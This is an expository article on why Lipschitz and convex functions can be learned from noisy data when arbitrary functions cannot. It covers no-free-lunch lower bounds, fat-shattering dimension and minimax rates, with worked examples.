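# Why convex and Lipschitz functions can be learned from data when arbitrary functions cannot

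## Learning a function from noisy data

Regression means estimating how an output depends on one or more inputs, from examples whose outputs contain some error. An economist might have records of what a few hundred factories produced with given amounts of labour and capital, and want to predict the output of another. If the economist assumes a formula with a few unknown coefficients, such as a straight line, they only have to estimate those coefficients from the data. In nonparametric regression, the learner assumes some general property of the unknown function instead of a formula, and how much they can learn from the data depends heavily on that property.

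A function is Lipschitz if its steepness is bounded, and convex if it curves upwards everywhere, with straight stretches allowed. The assumption of convexity often comes from theory about the subject matter. *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2017) gives examples from finance and economics. Finance theory requires the price of a call option to be a convex, decreasing function of its strike price. Economists often assume that production functions are concave, which means that their negatives are convex.

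### The model and its error

Write d for the number of inputs and n for the number of samples. Rescale each input to run from 0 to 1, so that an input X is a point of the unit cube [0,1]^d. The learner receives n independent pairs (X, Y), all from the same distribution, with

Y = f(X) + noise,

where the noise averages zero at every X. The unknown f is the regression function: f(x) is the mean output over all cases whose input is x. As Tibshirani and Wasserman (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression (and Classification)*, point out, one can always write the data this way. The stronger step, which they tell students to regard sceptically, is the usual further assumption that the noise is independent of the input.

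The learner uses the sample to build an estimate f̂. Its squared error, or risk, is the expected value of (f̂(X) − f(X))² at a new random input X from the same distribution as the sample, and ε denotes the square root of the risk. Comparing f̂ with f instead of Y leaves out the error due to noise, which no learner can reduce. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003) start from the fact that f minimises the mean squared error of predicting Y. The mean squared error of any other predictor g equals that of f, which comes entirely from noise, plus the expected value of (g(X) − f(X))².

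Because the error is an average over inputs, large mistakes on rare inputs add little to it. An estimate that is wrong by 10 on one input in 10,000, and exact elsewhere, has a squared error of 0.01. Some authors, including Guntuboyina and Sen, average over the sample points instead of new ones, so their error doesn't measure how accurate the estimate is between those points.

Sample complexity is the number of samples a learner needs to bring the error down to ε with a given probability, such as 95 per cent, whichever function in the assumed set is the true one. The minimax rate describes the same difficulty from the other side, with n given and the error to be found. Kur and Putterman (2022), in *Efficient Minimax Optimal Estimators For Multivariate Convex Regression*, define it in two steps. For a given estimator, find the function in the set on which its expected squared error is largest.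 Then take the estimator for which this worst case is smallest:

minimax risk = inf over f̂ of sup over f of E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²].

The minimax rate is how fast this number falls as n grows. If it falls like n^(−r), then reaching a root error of ε takes about ε^(−2/r) samples. Halving ε therefore takes four times as much data when r = 1, the usual rate for a formula with a fixed number of coefficients, and 256 times as much when r = 1/4.

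### Unrestricted, Lipschitz and convex functions

A function class is the set of functions that the learner assumes contains the true function. The unrestricted class contains every function on the cube with values between −B and B for some bound B. (Strictly, it contains only "measurable" functions, which excludes those so irregular that their averages are undefined.) For example, a function f of one input could be 0 or 1 on each of a million pieces of the interval from 0 to 1, with a separate coin toss deciding each value. Knowing f exactly on 999,999 pieces would not help predict its value on the last one.

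A function is Lipschitz with constant L if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y,

where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance. A zigzag with slopes L and −L qualifies, however many teeth it has. So each observation carries information about its neighbourhood: if L = 2 and f(0.5) = 1, then f(0.6) must lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The information fades with distance, and at 0 or at 1 the same observation allows anything between 0 and 2.

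A function is convex if

f(λx + (1−λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(y) for all x and y and every λ between 0 and 1,

which means that the straight line joining two points of the graph never runs below the graph. With one input, x² and |x − 1/2| are examples, and convexity amounts to a slope that never decreases from left to right. The zigzag fails at its first peak. Here information can travel far. If f(0) = f(1) = 1, then f is at most 1 everywhere between. If f(0.4) = f(0.5) = 0, then f cannot be negative at 0.9, since the line through two points of a convex graph lies on or below the graph outside the interval between them.

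Neither the Lipschitz class nor the convex class contains the other. The function −√x on [0,1] is convex and bounded, but its steepness grows without limit near 0, so it is not L-Lipschitz for any L. Much of the theory therefore deals with functions that are both convex and L-Lipschitz, and Kur and Putterman treat these separately from convex functions that are only assumed to be bounded.

### Tangent planes and steepness

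Convex functions lie on or above their tangent planes. At every point z inside the cube there is a vector g, a subgradient, with

f(y) ≥ f(z) + g·(y − z) for all y in the cube.

With one input, the slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right. It is at most g to the left of z and at least g to the right, so the graph stays on or above the line of slope g that touches it at z. At a kink, more than one line works. For example, the line for |x − 1/2| at x = 1/2 can have any slope from −1 to 1.

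It follows that a convex function is a supremum of affine functions (linear plus a constant). The tangent plane at each interior point z never rises above f and touches it at z, so inside the cube the maximum of these planes equals f. Conversely, any maximum of affine functions is convex, because each affine function satisfies the convexity inequality with equality and taking the maximum preserves the inequality. Max-affine functions, which are maxima of finitely many affine functions, are the usual estimates in convex regression. According to *Near-optimal Delta-convex Estimation of Lipschitz Functions* (2025), researchers choose them because they approximate any convex function at the best possible worst-case rate.

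The tangent inequality also reduces the search over all convex functions to a problem with finitely many unknowns. Chen, Sinclair and Lawless (2020), in *Nonparametric Regression*, show how to find the convex function with the smallest sum of squared errors on the sample. The unknowns are one fitted value and one slope vector per sample point, and the constraints are that no fitted value lies below the tangent plane at any other sample point. The estimate is the maximum of the n planes.

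If f is convex with values between −B and B, then it is Lipschitz with constant 2B/δ on the part of the cube at least δ from the edge. Let g be a subgradient of f at a point z in that part. The point at distance δ from z in the direction of g is still in the cube, and by the tangent inequality f is at least δ‖g‖ higher there than at z. Since f cannot rise by more than 2B, ‖g‖ ≤ 2B/δ. The constant must grow without limit near the edge, because the function that falls in a straight line from B at x = 0 to −B at x = δ, and then stays at −B, is convex and has steepness 2B/δ.

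Ferreira Pinto, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) remark in *Learning and Testing Convex Functions* that, without any bound on values or steepness, convexity is too weak an assumption even with one input. For example, a convex function on [0, 1] can be 0 up to x = 0.9999 and then climb with slope 10 million. In about nine cases out of ten, 1,000 uniformly distributed samples all miss the climb, so the data are the same as for the function that is 0 throughout. The squared distance between the two functions is about 33, and it grows without limit as the slope increases. *A Computational Framework for Multivariate Convex Regression and its Variants* (2015) proposes using a known Lipschitz bound to remedy the resulting overfitting.

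### Inductive bias

Many functions agree with any finite sample, so a learner needs an inductive bias, which is some ground for preferring one of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) considers a learner who tries to do without one by giving equal prior probability to every function from a finite set of inputs to k possible outputs. After this learner sees the outputs for all inputs but one, exactly k functions remain, one for each value of the missing output. These functions are still equally probable, so the data have taught the learner nothing about the missing output. Statisticians who use no prior probabilities face the same difficulty, and introduce a bias through their choice of hypotheses to test.

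The most common bias in learning theory is the choice of a function class. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) calls this a flat inductive bias, meaning that it treats some realities as possible and others as impossible. A guarantee then has the form "if the true function f belongs to the class, the error after n samples is at most some bound". The condition is necessary because the no-free-lunch theorems show that no useful guarantee holds for the class of all functions. Agnostic learning still relies on a class but allows f to lie outside it. It guarantees only that the learner does nearly as well as the best function in the class, which may itself be poor.

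The k-nearest-neighbours estimate predicts at x by averaging the outputs of the k sample points closest to x. Tibshirani and Wasserman cite the theorem that its squared error tends to zero for every regression function, provided that Y² has a finite mean and that k grows with n, but more slowly than n. Arbitrary functions still cannot be learned from a fixed number of samples, because the n needed for a small error depends on f, and no single n works for every f in the unrestricted class. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) likewise explains that the no-free-lunch theorems concern a fixed sample size, while consistency concerns the limit.

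Every guarantee also depends on assumptions about the sampling. According to *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), choosing the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample is justified only if the data are independent draws from one distribution. A learner with the right function class can still fail if the new inputs come from a different distribution.

### What "tractable" can mean

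Claims that convex or Lipschitz functions are tractable can mean quite different things.

In the weakest sense, a class is learnable if, for every target error and success probability, one finite number of samples is enough for every function in the class. Lipschitz functions are learnable in this sense, and so are convex functions, given suitable limits on their steepness or on the distribution of the sample points.

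A stricter meaning of "learnable" is that, with the number of inputs d fixed, the error falls at a good rate as n grows, and the exponent r determines that rate. Convexity gives a much larger r than a Lipschitz bound alone, but for both classes r shrinks towards zero as d grows, so the rate is good only when there are few inputs.

Tractability can also mean that, at a fixed accuracy, the necessary n grows like a power of d rather than exponentially. Ferreira Pinto and colleagues distinguish this question from the statistical literature on rates, which holds d constant and allows n to be more than exponential in d. For L-Lipschitz functions with normally distributed inputs, they find that d^(O(L²/ε²)) samples are enough. At fixed ε this is a power of d, but the exponent grows as ε shrinks. Ignoring the constant in the exponent and setting L = 1, ε = 1/2 gives d⁴ and ε = 1/10 gives d¹⁰⁰.

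Computing time is a separate question, because a sample may contain enough information for a good estimate even if no fast algorithm can extract it. The algorithm that Ferreira Pinto and colleagues give for convex Lipschitz functions needs only the sample size just mentioned, but its running time is exponential in d. For Lipschitz functions without convexity, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, reduce both the sample size and the running time to a power of d at fixed accuracy. Accurate prediction was already possible within such limits, but no fast method was known for producing an estimate that is itself Lipschitz everywhere, including on rare inputs that hardly affect the average error. They call this "a computational problem, not a statistical one".

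Kur and Putterman addressed a similar gap in convex regression with five or more inputs. Earlier estimators that reached the minimax rate had to search a list of candidate functions whose length grows exponentially in a power of n. Their estimator reaches the rate, up to logarithmic factors, in time n^(O(d)), which is polynomial in n when the number of inputs d is fixed, but they doubt it would work well in practice.

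### What proofs and experiments can establish

An upper bound is a proof that one method achieves a certain error on every function in a class. A lower bound is a proof that no possible method can achieve a smaller error on all of them. Together they determine the minimax rate. Some lower bounds apply only to certain algorithms. The one that Ferreira Pinto and colleagues prove for convex functions covers only algorithms that use the data through approximate averages of f(x)h(x), where the algorithm chooses the functions h. An algorithm that uses individual samples more cleverly might do better.

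Each proof relies on its own assumptions, some of them strong. Kur and Putterman assume that the learner knows the distribution of the inputs. Kandasamy, in *Nonparametric Methods*, derives an upper bound for Lipschitz functions by assuming that sample points are nowhere too sparse, which he calls "quite strong". Minimax results also describe the hardest function in the class, and a particular function may be easier to learn. For example, when the true function is a maximum of a few affine functions, the error of Kur and Putterman's estimator falls almost as fast as 1/n, whatever the worst-case rate.

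Experiments show how particular methods perform on particular data, so they cannot rule out a better method or a harder function. But they can show things that rates and orders of magnitude leave out. For example, the least squares estimator for convex functions is efficient in theory because its running time is polynomial in n, but Kur and Putterman cite experiments in which it could not handle large samples.

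## Proofs that nothing is guaranteed without a restriction

The no-free-lunch theorems are lower bounds that hold for every method. For squared error the proof takes only a few lines, and most other impossibility results for arbitrary functions use the same idea.

### Coin tosses on N points

Suppose the input X equals each of N points in the cube with probability 1/N, and a fair coin toss at each point decides whether f is 0 or 1 there. The learner gets n noiseless samples, along with the N points and their probabilities.

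A single sample misses a new random input X with probability 1 − 1/N, so all n samples miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^n. When they do, the data contain no information about f(X), because the coin at X is independent of all the other coins. Whatever number p the learner predicts, f(X) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the expected squared error is

p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2 = 1/4 + (p − 1/2)²,

which is at least 1/4. The average over the coin tosses and the sample therefore satisfies

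E[(f̂(X) − f(X))²] ≥ (1/4)(1 − 1/N)^n.

Every learner has an expected error at least this large on at least one of the 2^N functions, because its expected error on some function must be at least the average. That function depends on the learner. For example, a learner that ignores the data and always answers with the same function g makes no error if f is g.

With N = 1,000,000 and n = 10,000, the factor (1 − 1/N)^n is about 0.990 and the bound is about 0.2475. A learner with no data can get an error of 0.25 by predicting 1/2 everywhere, so 10,000 exact observations reduce that error by at most 1 per cent. The bound falls below 0.01 only when n exceeds about 3.2 million, more than three samples per point.

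This bound is on the average error, which a few very unlucky samples could in principle dominate. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) rules this out for functions with values 0 and 1, where the error is the probability of a wrong answer. If the domain has 2m points and the learner sees at most m of them, then every algorithm has some function and distribution on which its error is at least 1/10 with probability at least 1/10. The proof also starts from random values, then uses Markov's inequality to show that a large average error implies a substantial chance of a large error.

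With enough data, a learner can see almost all of a finite set of inputs, but the cube contains infinitely many points, so N has no upper limit. For any n, taking N = 1,000n gives a bound of about 0.24975, and increasing N brings it arbitrarily close to 1/4. The minimax risk for functions with values between 0 and 1 is therefore exactly 1/4 at every sample size, the same as with no data. For values between −B and B it is B². Knowing the distribution of the inputs does not help. If X is uniform on the cube, the same calculation works with N cells of equal volume and one coin toss per cell.

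Searching a smaller family of functions does not avoid the problem if the family can still approximate everything, as large neural networks can. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (2013) calls such a family universal, because restricting the search to it introduces no bias under any distribution. The paper states a theorem for outputs 0 and 1. If the domain has a distribution in which no single point has positive probability, as the cube does, then no sample size works for all distributions when the family is universal. *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (2009) shows that the same problem arises for general loss functions.

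### Convergence without a rate

The k-nearest-neighbours estimate nevertheless converges for every regression function f. This property is called universal consistency, which Drews and Kohler (2023) define in *Analysis of the expected L_2 error of an over-parametrized deep neural network* as convergence of the squared error to zero for all distributions of (X, Y). Universal consistency does not contradict the no-free-lunch bound, because the number of samples needed for a small error depends on f. Nearest neighbours will learn an f made of a million coin tosses from several million samples, but will need several billion for an f made of a billion tosses.

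Even for a single fixed distribution, convergence can be slower than any given rate. Suppose that half of the probability is spread evenly over 10^10 points, a quarter over another 10^100, an eighth over another 10^1000, and so on, and that a coin toss fixes the label of each point. Since each point has positive probability, a nearest-neighbour learner will eventually see it, and the error tends to zero. After 10^20 samples, the learner has seen almost all of the first group and almost none of the others, so its error is about 1/4. Halving that error takes roughly 10^100 samples, and halving it again takes roughly 10^1000. Larger groups make convergence even slower.

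Drews and Kohler cite a theorem of Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi (1996) that some distribution always makes the error fall arbitrarily slowly, so no rate can hold in general. For classification, *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) states that consistent learners exist on every separable metric space, a very general kind of domain that includes the cube, but that the class of all measurable functions requires arbitrarily slow rates. Drews and Kohler also prove that a neural network with far more parameters than samples, trained by gradient descent, is consistent for every distribution with bounded inputs and finite E[Y²]. But they have to assume that the regression function is smooth to say how fast the network's error falls.

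A learner can still measure its success afterwards. If all outputs and predictions lie between 0 and 1, then 10,000 fresh samples determine the mean squared error of predicting Y to within about 0.014, with 95 per cent confidence. This error includes the noise in the outputs, so a large value may mean that the learner has not yet found f, or that it has found f but the outputs are very noisy. Nobody can say in advance how many samples the learner will need to make the error small.

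Learning can be arbitrarily slow even for a class much smaller than that of all functions. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) constructs a countable class, one whose members can be listed as a first, a second, a third and so on, with this property. For any rate R(n) that decreases to zero and any learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which the squared error exceeds a constant multiple of R(n) for infinitely many n. The difficulty of learning a class therefore depends on the variety of patterns that its functions form on sets of points, which can be too great even in a countable class.

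### Fat-shattering dimension

The fat-shattering dimension measures this variety. Fix a gap γ > 0. A class shatters the points x₁, …, x_m at gap γ if there are thresholds r₁, …, r_m such that, for each of the 2^m ways of marking the points "high" or "low", the class contains a function f with

f(x_i) ≥ r_i + γ/2 at every high point, and f(x_i) ≤ r_i − γ/2 at every low point.

The fat-shattering dimension at gap γ is the largest m for which such points exist, or infinity if there is no largest m. For example, the functions of one input with Lipschitz constant 1 shatter the points 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 at gap 1/4, because a function can move between −1/8 and 1/8 from any point to the next. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) use this convention in *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* and credit Kearns and Schapire with introducing the idea to learning theory. Many other papers write r_i ± γ, so their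 dimension at γ is the dimension here at 2γ.

The central theorem is that a bounded class of functions is agnostically learnable if and only if its fat-shattering dimension is finite at every gap. Learnable here means that the excess error over the best function in the class, in the worst case over all distributions, tends to zero as the sample size n grows. Dawid and Tewari (2022), in *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes*, state the theorem for the absolute error |f̂(X) − Y|. With bounded outputs, using squared error instead changes how many samples are needed but not which classes are learnable.

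The dimension must be finite. Suppose a class of functions with values between −R and R shatters m points at gap γ. The m points are equally likely, and a coin toss at each one decides whether its output is R or −R. At a point outside the sample, any prediction between −R and R is off by R on average. But the class contains a function that is at least r_i + γ/2 at each point i where the output is R, and at most r_i − γ/2 where it is −R. Its error is at most R − r_i − γ/2 in the first case and R + r_i − γ/2 in the second, so its average error over the coin tosses is at most R − γ/2. If the dimension is infinite, m can be made so large that nearly all the points are outside the sample, and the learner then does worse on average than the best function in the class by almost γ/2.

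In the other direction, the proof counts how many different functions the class contains, looking only at n points and ignoring small differences. For unrestricted functions the count is at least 2^n, enough to fit any outputs. Aiyer and colleagues prove that if the dimension is finite at every gap, the logarithm of the count grows no faster than log n. With so few candidates, none is likely to fit the sample well by luck. The sample averages of all functions in the class are then simultaneously close to their true averages, which is called uniform convergence. A learner can therefore pick the function with the smallest error on the sample.

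Aiyer and colleagues also show what happens when the dimension is finite only at large gaps. For every bounded class and every γ > 0, three statements are equivalent:

- A learner can come within γ/2 of the best function in the class, plus an excess that vanishes as n grows.
- Uniform convergence holds up to an error of γ.
- The dimension is finite at every gap larger than γ.

The class of all functions with values between 0 and 0.1 has infinite dimension at gaps up to 0.1 and dimension zero at larger gaps, so by the theorem no learner can guarantee an error below 0.05. Always predicting 0.05 guarantees an error of at most 0.05.

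Establishing the exact scale took almost three decades. Alon and colleagues proved in 1997 that finite dimension at gap γ gives uniform convergence up to cγ, for a constant c of at least 10, and Bartlett and Long then reduced c to anything above 2. In 2001 Long obtained the exact value of γ/2 for learning. Aiyer and colleagues obtained the same value for uniform convergence and also reduced the sample size. For a class of dimension D and an excess error η, they reduced it from order D/η³ in Long's result to order D/η², which is a hundred times fewer examples at η = 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors.

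### An exception without noise

If the outputs contain no noise and the true function belongs to the class, a finite dimension is sufficient but not necessary. Attias, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Learners for Realizable Regression*, give an example that goes back to a 1994 paper. Cut the domain into m pieces, numbered from 0 to m − 1. Each string of bits b₀, b₁, …, b_{m−1} defines a function whose value on piece j is

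(3/4)b_j + (1/8)(b₀ + b₁/2 + b₂/4 + …).

The value is at least 3/4 if b_j = 1 and less than 1/4 if b_j = 0, so the class shatters a set with one point from each piece, at gap 1/2. The small second term is the same on every piece and encodes the whole string. For example, if m = 3 and the bits are 1, 0, 1, the second term is 0.15625. Multiplying it by 8 gives 1.25, which is 1.01 in binary, and these digits are the three bits. One exact observation therefore identifies the function, however large m is. Attias and colleagues use this to show that a class of infinite dimension can be learnable from a single sample.

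The trick depends on reading many digits of one output. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 hides all but the first few. Attias and colleagues cite the 1994 paper as showing that the fat-shattering dimension does determine learnability when there is noise.

For Lipschitz functions, noise-free data make no such difference. *Margin in Abstract Spaces* (Ashlagi, Livni and colleagues, 2026) considers classes that contain the negative of each member and every weighted average of members. It proves that if such a class shatters a set of points at gap γ, its functions can take any combination of values between −γ/2 and γ/2 at those points. The value at one point then need not reveal anything about another, so the coin-toss argument works without noise. With m shattered points and n examples, the expected squared error is at least (γ/2)²(1 − 1/m)^n.

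### The dimension of each class

The unrestricted class shatters every finite set of points, at any gap up to 2B, so its dimension is infinite.

If L-Lipschitz functions shatter two points x and x′ at gap γ, and the threshold at x is at least as high as the one at x′, then some function in the class is high at x and low at x′. Its values at the two points differ by at least γ, so the points must be at least γ/L apart. *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* (Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer, 2013) uses this argument to bound the dimension by the largest number of points that fit into the domain at that spacing. In the cube this number is of order (L/γ)^d. The bound is tight, as *Sample Compression for Real-Valued Learners* (2018) also notes. If points x_i are at least γ/L apart and each is assigned a value y_i of γ/2 or −γ/2, in any pattern, then the function min_i (y_i + L‖x − x_i‖)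 is L-Lipschitz and equals y_i at each x_i.

A learner cannot reduce this number by searching only a well-chosen subset of the Lipschitz functions. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) prove in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* that any family of L-Lipschitz functions that approximates every bounded L-Lipschitz function to within ε everywhere has a dimension of order (L/ε)^d at scale ε.

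The domain must be bounded as well. On the whole real line, 1-Lipschitz functions shatter the infinitely many points 0, γ, 2γ and so on. Ashlagi and colleagues study a version of the problem where the learner predicts only the sign of f, and f is never close to zero. They show that the Lipschitz functions on a metric space are learnable in this version exactly when, for every radius, finitely many balls of that radius can cover the space. The cube satisfies this condition.

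For functions that are both convex and L-Lipschitz, one can build a shattered set from tangent planes. Let c be the centre of the cube and let

q(x) = (L/√d)‖x − c‖²,

which is convex and nowhere steeper than L. The tangent plane to q at z is lower than q at x by exactly (L/√d)‖x − z‖². Take a grid of points with spacing s and any pattern of high and low, and let f be the maximum of the tangent planes at the high points. (If there are no high points, let f be a low constant.) At a high point f equals q. At a low point all of these planes are at least (L/√d)s² below q, because each touches q at least a distance s away. The grid is therefore shattered at gap γ = (L/√d)s², and it has about (1/s)^d points, which is of order (L/γ)^(d/2).

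No shattered set can be much larger. *Covering Numbers for Convex Functions* (Guntuboyina and Sen, 2012) builds on a theorem of Bronshtein about bounded convex functions that are also L-Lipschitz. By that theorem, their metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to approximate all of them to within ε everywhere, is of order ε^(−d/2). A class that shatters m points contains 2^m functions, any two of which differ by at least γ at one of the points. No approximating function can be within γ/3 of two of them, so at least 2^m approximating functions are needed, and m is at most of order (L/γ)^(d/2) when B and L are of similar size.

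The table gives the number of points in the two grids for L = 1 and γ = 0.01. The true dimensions are at least this large.

| Number of inputs d | L-Lipschitz | Convex and L-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 11 |
| 2 | 10,201 | 81 |
| 4 | about 104 million | 4,096 |
| 10 | about 10^20 | about 60 million |

Convex and Lipschitz functions can be learned because the gap must shrink as the number of shattered points grows. Unrestricted functions can jump by 2B between neighbouring points however many points there are. Convexity halves the exponent in the number of points that can be shattered at a given gap. This greatly reduces that number for functions of ten inputs, but it still grows exponentially with d.

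### Convex functions that are only bounded

With two or more inputs, convex functions with values between 0 and 1 have infinite dimension if nothing limits their steepness. To see this, let the domain be the disc of radius 1 around the origin, and place m points u₁, …, u_m at equal distances along its edge. Let h = 1 − cos(2π/m), so that u_i·u_j ≤ 1 − h for any two different points. For any chosen subset S of the points, define

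f_S(x) = max over i in S of max(0, (u_i·x − 1 + h)/h).

u_i·x is how far x lies in the direction of u_i, and on the disc it reaches its maximum of 1 only at u_i. So f_S is 0 except in a thin cap of depth h next to each chosen point, where it rises linearly to 1 at that point. It is 0 at all the points not chosen. It is convex because it is a maximum of affine functions, and it lies between 0 and 1 on the disc. Since S can be any subset, these functions realise all 2^m patterns at gap 1, and m can be arbitrarily large.

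The coin-toss bound now applies unchanged. If a million points on the edge of a disc are equally likely, a learner that knows f to be convex and between 0 and 1 still has, for some f, an expected error of at least 0.2475 after 10,000 noise-free samples. Convexity limits the value at a point between other points, but no point on the edge lies between any others.

The unit square has straight edges, but the same thing happens there. Take the points (10^(−i), 10^(−(m−i))) for i = 0, 1, …, m, and for each one the affine function

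1 − (10^i x + 10^(m−i) y)/10.

Each point's function is at most 1 on the square, equals 0.8 at that point and is negative at all the others. The maximum of 0 and any selection of these functions is convex and between 0 and 1. It equals 0.8 at the selected functions' points and 0 at the others, so the m + 1 points are shattered at gap 0.8. With more than two inputs, the functions can depend on just two of them.

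With one input, however, bounded values are enough. A convex function on [0, 1] with values between −B and B first falls by at most 2B and then rises by at most 2B, so it moves by at most 4B in total. Suppose that such functions shatter m points at gap γ. Take one function f that is high at the first point, low at the second, and so on, and another function g with the opposite pattern. The difference f − g is at least γ at the first point, at most −γ at the second, and so on, so it moves by at least 2γ(m − 1) in total. But f and g each move by at most 4B, so f − g moves by at most 8B, and m is at most 1 + 4B/γ.

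A Lipschitz condition makes a guarantee possible when there are several inputs. The functions on the disc have steepness 1/h, which is about 50,000 for 1,000 points. If steepness cannot exceed 10, the construction works for at most 13 points.

The alternative is to restrict the distribution of the inputs. If they are uniform on the disc, the caps next to all 1,000 points together contain only about 0.0036 per cent of the inputs, so a learner that always predicts 0 has an error of at most 0.00004 on every f_S. Guntuboyina and Sen find the same contrast in the metric entropy of bounded convex functions on the cube. If the approximation has to be close everywhere, no finite set of functions can approximate them all. With one input, for example, any two of the functions max(0, 1 − 2^j t) for j = 1, 2, 3, … are at least 1/2 apart at some t, but they differ appreciably only near t = 0. If the approximation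 only has to be close on average over the cube, the entropy is finite and of order ε^(−d/2), as it is with a Lipschitz bound. A uniform distribution therefore makes bounded convex functions learnable, although it made no difference for arbitrary ones.

How much a well-behaved distribution helps also depends on the dimension of the inputs. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) considers samples drawn from a standard normal distribution in d dimensions, with a size exponential in d. It finds that, with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as d grows, every subset of the sample can be enclosed in a convex set that contains no other sample points. The distance to a convex set is a convex function of position, so a steep enough multiple of it is 0 on the chosen subset and at least 1 on the rest of the sample. Unless the sample is larger than this, a convex function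 with no limit on steepness can fit any pattern of zeros and ones in the data, as it can on the edge of the disc.

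## The best possible error rates for each class

A class with finite fat-shattering dimension is learnable, and its minimax rate shows how much data is needed to learn it. As the number of samples n grows, the smallest possible worst-case squared error falls like n^(−2/(d+2)) for L-Lipschitz functions of d inputs, and like n^(−4/(d+4)) for those that are also convex. The same calculation gives the lower bound in both cases.

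### Bumps that the noise hides

The calculation uses coin tosses again, this time to add small bumps to a function that the learner knows. Cut the cube into m^d cells with sides of length 1/m, and toss a coin for each cell to decide whether to add a bump of height h that falls to zero at the cell's edge. Let the inputs be uniform on the cube and the noise normal with variance σ².

About n·m^(−d) samples land in each cell, and a bump raises the mean of each of their outputs by at most h. Samples in other cells contain no information about this cell's coin. The reliability of the best test for a bump depends only on one ratio: the sum of the squared bump heights at the cell's sample points, divided by σ². If the ratio is 1, the best test is wrong 31 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for a guess. So the learner cannot reliably tell whether a cell has a bump as long as

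n·m^(−d)·h² ≤ σ².

Suppose that after seeing the data, the learner assigns probability p to the bump being present. At an input where the bump has height b, the expected squared error is at least p(1−p)b². This equals b²/4 if p is still 1/2, and it is not much less on average when the condition holds. Over the whole cube, the error is of order h². Wider cells allow higher bumps, so the strongest lower bound comes from the widest cells that satisfy the condition.

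If f only has to be L-Lipschitz, the bump can be a tent with slope L, whose height is L/(2m). Ignoring constant factors, put h = L/m. The condition then holds with equality when m^(d+2) = nL²/σ², and the error is of order

L²/m² = L^(2d/(d+2))·(σ²/n)^(2/(d+2)).

With one input, L = σ = 1, and n = 1,000, this gives m = 10. Each cell gets about 100 samples, and their average output has a standard error of 0.1, while the tent's peak is only 0.05 high.

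A row of tents is not convex. Bumps can be added to a convex function only where it curves enough to stay convex. For example, we can divide [0, 1] into m equal pieces and, on some of them, replace the arc of x² with its chord. The function remains convex because its slope still never decreases. On a piece from u to v, the chord lies above the arc by (x − u)(v − x), which is at most 1/(4m²). For m = 10 this is 0.0025, a twentieth of the height of the tent. Guntuboyina and Sen (2013) use such chords to prove the one-input lower bound in *Global risk bounds and adaptation in univariate convex regression*.

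Guntuboyina and Sen had already extended the construction to several inputs in their paper on covering numbers. They start from the quadratic (x₁² + … + x_d²)/d and, for each cell, take the affine function that equals the quadratic at the cell's corners. The maximum of the quadratic and any selection of these affine functions is convex. Inside a cell of side 1/m, the affine function again rises above the quadratic by at most 1/(4m²), and the cells are spaced apart so that the bumps don't overlap.

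No other convex function could hide much higher bumps in this way. A bump of height h and width 1/m bends downwards at its top with a curvature of about h·m², and the function underneath must bend upwards at least as much. But the slope of an L-Lipschitz function can change by at most 2L from one side of the cube to the other, so its curvature cannot be much more than L in most cells. That leaves h = L/m². The condition now holds with equality when m^(d+4) = nL²/σ², and the error is of order

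L²/m⁴ = L^(2d/(d+4))·(σ²/n)^(4/(d+4)).

*Convex Regression in Multidimensions* (Kur, Gao and colleagues, 2020) bounds the minimax risk above and below by constant multiples of this expression when the sample points lie on a regular grid. The constants depend only on d, and the bounds hold once n is large enough.

If the class allows bumps of height m^(−α), the same calculation gives an error of order n^(−2α/(d+2α)). Charles Stone proved in 1982 that this is the minimax rate for functions with α bounded derivatives. Lipschitz functions have the rate for α = 1, and convex Lipschitz functions the rate for α = 2.

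### Matching upper bounds

A counting argument shows that some method attains these rates, which the bumps alone do not establish. The method starts with the shortest list of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of one on the list. The logarithm of the list's length is the metric entropy V(ε). The method then chooses the function on the list with the smallest sum of squared errors on the sample.

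Suppose first that the true function f is on the list. If the noise is normal, another function g at a root mean squared distance δ from f on the sample points fits the data better than f with probability at most exp(−nδ²/(8σ²)). The list contains e^V(ε) functions, so when nδ² is somewhat larger than 8σ²V(ε), any function at distance δ or more is unlikely to fit better than f. The function chosen from the list therefore has a squared error of order σ²V(ε)/n. For a million candidates and σ = 1, V is about 13.8, and about 11,000 samples are enough to rule out those more than 0.1 from f.

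In general f is not on the list, but some function on it is within ε, which adds an error of order ε². The total is of order

ε² + σ²V(ε)/n.

A finer list makes the first term smaller and the second larger. The sum is smallest, up to a constant factor, when the two terms are equal, that is, when nε² = σ²V(ε). If V(ε) is of order ε^(−v) and σ = 1, this gives

ε² = n^(−2/(v+2)).

No method can do better than this balance, up to a constant. Balázs (2016), in *Convex Regression*, adapts a theorem of Yang and Barron (1999) to show that if the entropy is bounded above and below by constant multiples of ε^(−v), then with normal noise the minimax error is at least of order n^(−2/(v+2)). The proof bounds the information about f that a sample can contain. Identifying the function on the list closest to f takes V(ε) units of information, measured in natural logarithms, and the outputs can contain at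 most about nε²/(2σ²) units beyond that. These two amounts are of the same order at the balance point, but the class has many more functions that are a small fraction of ε apart, too many to distinguish with this much information. The learner must therefore confuse some of them and make an error of order ε.

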